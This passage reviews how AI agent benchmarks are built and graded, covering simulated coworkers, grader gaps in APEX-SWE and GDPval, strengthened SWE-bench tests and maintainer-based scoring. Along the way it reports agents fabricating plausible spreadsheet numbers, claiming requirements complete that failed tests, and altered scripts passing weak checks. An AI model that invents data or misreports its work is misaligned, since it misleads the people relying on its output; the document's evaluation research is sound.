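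Errors in simulating colleagues could raise or lower an agent's score. Simulated colleagues who are too helpful make the work too easy. Studies reviewed in *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) found that agents' reliability depends heavily on whether users present realistic difficulties, such as vague requests and mid-sentence corrections. But a simulated colleague who forgets a fact or steps out of character can make an agent fail through no fault of its own.

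Developers can limit the damage by controlling what the simulated people do. According to Barres and colleagues in CoworkerBench, the simulated coworkers in ORGWorld speak lines that its developers wrote. This makes a day easier to repeat, but a coworker with fixed lines can't respond sensibly to a question nobody foresaw. In CoworkerBench, a language model chooses most of the words, while ordinary code decides when each coworker gets to act. CoworkerBench's developers discard any run in which a scripted event didn't happen as written.

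They also tested whether the choice of model for the coworkers matters. Three agents repeated 30 tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3.1 or GPT-6.2 Astra playing everyone else, and no agent's success rate changed significantly. In a separate check, coworkers broke their rules in a way that could affect the result in 2.9% of runs. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on one model's quirks, but much weaker evidence that the coworkers resemble people. All three models could be too patient, and the developers acknowledge that their coworkers may be more cooperative than real ones. The professionals who did the workdays rated them 3.8 out of 5 for realism on average, which is encouraging, but a day can feel realistic even if agents perform differently on it than they would at work.

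A direct test would put people in some of the colleagues' roles and compare the agents' results with those from the simulation. Ahmed and Khalil did part of this by comparing setbacks in their simulation with those that real workers had met in Cairo. For an office, the developers could start with simple measures, such as how long colleagues take to reply, how often they answer a different question from the one the agent asked, and how often they approve something without the authority to do so.

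### Changing one condition at a time

Leaving colleagues out of a benchmark also has advantages. If an agent has the policy, the receipts and permission to edit, and still puts a train ticket under office supplies, the cause is almost certainly technical. A failed ORGWorld day, by contrast, could come from a wrong figure, a late message or a forgotten approval. Barres and colleagues accept that holding the organization constant can be essential for measuring technical skill. A test without colleagues also suits a company that plans to use the agent only to categorize expenses.

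Their proposal for getting both kinds of information is to keep the technical task about the same and vary the organizational conditions. A developer could start with 40 transactions, a written policy and full authority to edit the ledger. In another version, the transactions and the correct answers would be identical, but a colleague would hold the policy. In a third, the agent would have the policy and need a manager's approval for each correction. The cost of each condition is then a simple difference:

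cost of a condition = success rate without it − success rate with it

The two versions of the phone-support tasks in τ²-bench already work this way, as does a more recent software benchmark, *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026). It gives agents 101 programming assignments in simulated firms where 26 colleagues hold many of the requirements. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. When two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, received all the requirements at the start, their test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments.

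Gathering information from colleagues therefore explains some of the missing work, but something else kept the agents from finishing. Claude Opus 5.5 put its first question to the right colleague in 93% of cases but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When colleagues postponed answering, agents didn't ask again. Agents also didn't build some of the requirements they had obtained, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests. The experiment also shows that an all-or-nothing score can hide the effect of a condition. Someone who looked only at completed assignments would have concluded that having to ask colleagues made no difference.

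Testers can also vary the workload. In Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*, three agent systems completed 16.7% of their tasks when they had 12 to handle at once, and 8.7% when they had 46. An agent with more tasks has to decide more often what to do next, which falls under timing, one of the six dimensions.

Changing only one condition of a task is difficult. An approval rule requires the agent to persuade a manager, but also to write a message and wait for a reply, so it changes both authority and timing. The developer could limit the change in timing by having the manager reply immediately, though this would make the task somewhat less realistic.

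Conditions can also make each other worse. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of expense checks in the basic version, 80% when a manager has to approve corrections, and 85% when there is a deadline. If the two drops simply added up, it would succeed on 75% with both conditions. But if the manager is slow to reply, the agent may have to choose between missing the deadline and acting without approval, and its success could fall to 50%. Testing each of the six conditions separately takes seven versions of a task, including the basic one, and would not reveal this. Testing every combination takes 2⁶ = 64 versions, more than most developers could build and check. A company could instead test the few combinations that occur in its own work, such as a slow manager at the end of the month.

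## What the score checks and what the work requires

A task can include the real job's vague request, cluttered shared drive and slow manager and still produce a misleading score, because the score reflects only what the grader checks. Suppose an agent corrects the categories of all 40 transactions in a clerk's ledger but also rounds every amount to the nearest dollar. A grading program that only compares the category column with an answer key gives it 40 out of 40, even though the books no longer match the bank statements.

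Hua and colleagues propose that developers publish a one-page record with four fields, so that readers can see what a score leaves out. For the spreadsheet version of the expense check, the record might look like this:

| Field | Question it answers | Expense check |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | Which work does the task stand for? | Checking entries against rules and updating official records |
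| Tested setting | Under what conditions does the agent work? | One spreadsheet and a one-page list of categories, starting after someone has exported the data |
| Required work product | What must the work leave for the next person or system? | Correct categories, all other data unchanged, and a note of which entries changed |
| Evaluated result | Which part of the work product does the score check? | The category column |

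When developers set up a test, they make some choices for the agent. If they provide a selected set of documents, for example, they have already chosen the evidence. But the record is most useful for comparing the work product that is required with the result that is evaluated, because anything required but not evaluated has no effect on the score.

### Eighteen kinds of work

Hua and colleagues don't use occupations to describe the activity a benchmark task represents, because each occupation mixes several kinds of work. The same piece of work can also belong to different activities. Someone who compiles a table from a set of reports may be finishing an analysis or running a check for an audit, and the standards the table has to meet depend on which it is.

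O*NET's own work activities didn't suit them either. They considered the intermediate and detailed activities too fine to label consistently. They wanted categories based on what the work transforms and what it produces, and the 41 general activities, which Wang and colleagues used to map benchmarks, organize work differently.

The researchers took the O*NET task statements for occupations that need at least medium preparation and removed a few that were mostly physical labor, performance or routine clerical work. That left 12,464 statements. A clustering program sorted 8,372 of them into 108 groups by meaning, and the researchers merged these groups by hand into 18 activities: analysis, administration, design, inspection, troubleshooting, record-keeping, teaching, procedure execution, representation, coordination, creative production, fabrication, appraisal, advising, investigation, emergency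 response, self-study and rule enforcement. Analysis is the largest, with 1,732 statements, and rule enforcement is the smallest, with 30.

Two reviewers first saw only example tasks, and one recognized 15 of the 18 activities while the other recognized 16. Both matched all 18 correctly once they had the definitions. The least clear boundary was between procedure execution and record-keeping, which is unsurprising because updating a record usually means following a procedure.

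Each activity has a list of what its product should preserve. For an inspection, that includes the standard applied, what was examined, and what did or didn't comply. For record-keeping, it includes where the data came from and which fields changed. A developer who labels the expense check with both activities will notice that a product with only a column of categories lacks most of this information.

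### Evaluation gaps and scope boundaries

Graders always leave some requirements unchecked, and not every omission is a flaw. Hua and colleagues classify omissions by where the unchecked requirement comes from. An omission is an evaluation gap if the task's own materials, including the reference solution, state the requirement, or if the requirement follows from what the benchmark claims to measure. The developer should then add the check or narrow the benchmark's claims. If an analyst has only inferred the requirement from how such work usually proceeds, the omission is a scope boundary. The score is then still valid for what the benchmark claims to measure, but it doesn't support conclusions about the wider job.

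In the expense check, if the instructions ask for a list of changed entries but the program doesn't check it, that is an evaluation gap. If the instructions don't mention a list, and the benchmark claims only to test whether agents can categorize expenses, the auditor's need for one falls outside the benchmark's scope boundary.

The rule is clear enough for others to check how it was applied, but a developer can turn a gap into a boundary by deleting a sentence from the instructions. This makes the record look better without making the test more informative. Broad claims are also hard to classify. Hua and colleagues treat sign-off and archiving as outside GDPval's claims, but GDPval is meant to measure realistic, economically valuable work, and a stricter reader could say that such work includes getting sign-off.

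### A script that uploads the wrong users

Their most thorough example comes from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark from Mercor. The agent must write a Python script that uploads a local file of users, `users.csv`, to a dated folder in a simulated cloud storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and that a correctly formatted, non-empty file arrives at the right place. None of them compares the uploaded rows with the original file.

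Hua and colleagues ran the reference solution and three altered scripts through the six tests. The first altered script uploads five dummy users from an internal specification instead of the real ones, the second uploads only the first row, and the third scrambles every email address. All four scripts passed all six tests. When the researchers added one check that compares the uploaded rows with `users.csv`, the reference solution still passed and all three altered scripts failed.

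This is an evaluation gap, because the instructions say to upload the local file. The benchmark's rubric lists reading `users.csv` as a criterion, but it doesn't require comparing the rows either, and only the tests determine whether an agent passes. In terms of the 18 activities, the tests check the procedure but not the record-keeping.

The altered scripts show what the tests would accept, not what agents submit. Agents probably read and upload the right file far more often than they scramble the addresses. But they sometimes invent data when they get stuck. One agent that couldn't read images of bills filled its spreadsheet with plausible numbers.

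### The other public tasks

To find out whether this task was unusual, Hua and colleagues read the tests for all 25 public tasks in the same part of APEX-SWE, where agents connect cloud and business services. In each task, a source such as a data file or a set of customer tickets determines what the output should contain.

| Do the tests compare the output with its source? | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Yes, every element that the source determines | 12 |
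| Some elements | 10 |
| No | 3 |

In 13 of the 25 tasks, an agent could change content it was supposed to carry over and still pass. One of these tasks requires the agent to archive support tickets and report how quickly staff resolved them. A script that never opens the ticketing system, uploads a table with headings but no rows, and reports zero archived tickets passes all 14 tests.

Most of the weak tests are for tasks that produce many records. Of the 12 fully checked tasks, 10 produce a single record or value, such as one ticket copied to another system. Of the other 13 tasks, 11 produce collections. A test writer can easily check one ticket number by hand, but checking a whole table takes a few more lines of code.

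The researchers ran altered scripts to confirm the problem in only two of the tasks and judged the rest from the test code. Two researchers coded the tasks separately and agreed on 21 of 25. A third, using clarified definitions, agreed with the final coding on all 25, though these were the same tasks that had prompted the clarifications. The researchers had to work from a public copy of the benchmark because the official one was returning errors in October 2026. These limitations don't cast much doubt on the overall finding, since anyone with the test code can check whether it contains a comparison.

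### A grant form and a Treasury figure

In the GDPval case, a federal grant manager has to produce a risk assessment tool for reviewing applicants. The prompt names the relevant federal regulations but supplies no documents. Experts compare the result with a professional's, and a public 54-point rubric covers formatting, length, topics and citations. The rubric has two evaluation gaps. It leaves out the prompt's requirement that the tool work for every type of applicant. It also requires a yes/no question on every topic, although the prompt makes an exception for conflicts of interest, so an agent that follows the prompt could lose points. Experts who compare whole documents may well notice these problems, which makes their verdicts better evidence than the rubric score.

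OfficeQA Pro is meant to test reasoning grounded in a large collection of US Treasury Bulletins. One question requires the agent to find monthly defense spending for 1940 and 1953, look up a consumer price index, and calculate an inflation-adjusted comparison. The grader checks only the final number. Hua and colleagues count the unchecked monthly totals, price index and sources as evaluation gaps, because an agent could produce the right number from memory. This seems less serious than the gap in APEX-SWE. An agent is unlikely to get the right number from the wrong figures, so a correct answer is decent evidence that the calculation was sound. But the number alone doesn't help a colleague who has to verify it. Hua and colleagues suggest also requiring the cited tables and extracted values, so that developers can report how often agents get the right answer and how often they can also support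 it.

These are single tasks that the researchers picked as illustrations. They can't show how common such gaps are in either benchmark.

### Stronger tests for software

Researchers have measured the gap most thoroughly in software, where they can rerun old solutions against new tests. SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review before merging. Developers wrote each set of tests to confirm that one particular fix worked, not to catch every wrong fix an agent might try.

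In one task from Django, a tool for building websites, the agent has to change how the software passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the correct fix converts it first. The original tests only use passwords that are already text, so 25 patches pass without converting it. Those patches fail when a test uses a number as the password.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks in two stages. First, GPT-5 wrote new tests and then added more to cover lines of code that the fix affects but no test had run. Next, it wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed the original tests, and then wrote tests to reject any that also passed the new ones.

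The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, or about 20%. The patches all came from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. Scores fell by 14.6 percentage points on average. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell from first place to fifth.

Stronger tests can reject correct fixes that differ from the reference. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 test sets by hand and found this problem in 53, which they corrected. When they left out those 53 tasks instead, the average drop was 11.2 points, so the result doesn't depend on the corrections. They also examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

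Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent scored only 45.9% overall, the average drop was 16.5 points. (The sample includes only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the drop on the whole benchmark would be smaller.)

The original tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, tests from pull requests may reject valid solutions because developers wrote them for one specific change. Flawed tests were one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. An agent's score could therefore understate its true success rate on some tasks and overstate it on others, although Yu and colleagues' results suggest that lenient tests affected leading agents' scores more.

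### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it works. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 patches by people that the projects had already merged. They reviewed the patches as they would any other contribution, without knowing which came from AI.

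The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR expressed each model's result as a share of that figure:

adjusted merge rate = share of the model's patches that maintainers accept ÷ 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted has an adjusted merge rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, merge rates were about 24 percentage points lower than test scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap between merge rates and test scores was 35 points.

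Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, test scores rose a lot, but the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly changed. The gain came mainly from patches that passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality.

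METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. The exact figures are uncertain because the tasks don't vary much in length, but METR considers the gap between the two horizons robust. It is unclear whether merge rates are also improving more slowly than test scores. They gained 9.6 fewer points a year, but this difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release.

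Sonnet 4.5 is the newest model in the study, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The review was also somewhat artificial. Maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

METR found few patches that the tests had wrongly rejected. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and would have accepted one for only one of them. (METR didn't choose these patches at random.)

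### Benchmarks that grade like a maintainer

Benchmark developers can make a score better reflect whether a maintainer would merge the code by building the maintainer's standards into the grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

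The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and lesser points such as readability. The score for a patch is

score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker; otherwise, the weighted share of all criteria it meets

Ordinary tests check whether the patch works. If the agent has to write its own tests, the grader runs them on the original, faulty program, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault. Other checks limit which files and how many lines the agent may change. For qualities that are hard to test, a language model reads the patch and judges it against the maintainer's written criteria.

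One task shows what these criteria add. The agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users see the same text either way, so testing the output can't reveal the difference. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will be written there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch gets zero.

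In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a version of the benchmark with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. This version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent can infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a request is about a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix both.

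| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score, 45.5%. Patches that clear every blocker usually lose some points on the lesser criteria, so the share of its patches that clear every blocker must be at least 45.5% and is probably higher. The score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches.

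The new version separates models much more clearly. Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3 by about 28 points on the new version, compared with about 10 on the old one. Cognition changed the tasks and the criteria together, so nobody can tell how much of the wider gap comes from stricter grading. Outsiders also can't easily check the grading, because Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private to prevent models from training on them.

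### Easy checks and hard ones

Some of these gaps are easy to close. Adding one check to APEX-SWE would supply the missing comparison. Yu and colleagues spent about $5 for each task whose tests they strengthened. The model's first draft of new tests, before either stage of refinement, accounted for about 70% of the eventual drop in scores. Developers have little excuse for skipping this work, at least when the right answer is in a file that the test can read.

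Quality standards take much more effort to write down than tests. A test has one right outcome, but two patches can both work and still differ in how well they fit the rest of the program. For each FrontierCode criterion, the maintainer has to decide whether it is a blocker and how much it should weigh. The maintainer then tries to earn a good score with a deliberately bad solution, tries to fail with a valid but unusual one, and writes four solutions that should land at different points on the scale. Even then, the resulting standards describe only what one project's maintainers want.

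Maintainers also sometimes disagree with past decisions. In METR's study, they turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, yet they rated these patches about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches. A grader that gives zero for one failed blocker exaggerates these small differences.

In the expense check, a program can easily confirm that the amounts haven't changed and that the agent's list of corrections matches the ledger. Deciding whether the explanation for an unusual dinner would satisfy an auditor takes judgment, and two auditors might disagree.

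### Review and revision on the job

Human developers' patches often fail their first review too. A maintainer asks for changes and the developer revises the patch, sometimes more than once. The agents in METR's study had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents can't write acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

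The human baseline in that study favors people in one respect, because the merged patches already included any revisions the maintainers had requested. Nobody measured how many first drafts by people would pass. FrontierCode sets a higher standard. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition reports that its reviews often found cases the original had missed. An agent that matched the project's own developers could fail some of these tasks.

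Revision could make a large difference. Suppose maintainers accept half of an agent's patches at first, and each revised patch again has an even chance. After r rounds of revision, the share accepted is

share accepted = 1 − (1 − 0.5)^(r + 1)

With two rounds, that is 87.5%, and maintainers would review each patch 1.75 times on average instead of once. Real agents would probably do better than this on patches that need tidying and worse on patches based on a misunderstanding of the problem.

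The agent's usefulness then depends on how long the reviews take compared with writing the code. METR had earlier found that open-source developers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools, and considers that result slightly less surprising given how many test-passing patches weren't ready to merge. METR suggests measuring how long agents and people each take to get a patch through review. That would be a fairer comparison than the first-attempt merge rate, which is mainly useful to a company that wants to accept an agent's work without comments.

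Revision also helps only with faults that a reviewer notices. A maintainer reading a patch can see right away that a warning bypasses the new function. But a manager who hears that the user file is in cloud storage, and finds a file with the right name there, has no particular reason to open it and compare the email addresses.
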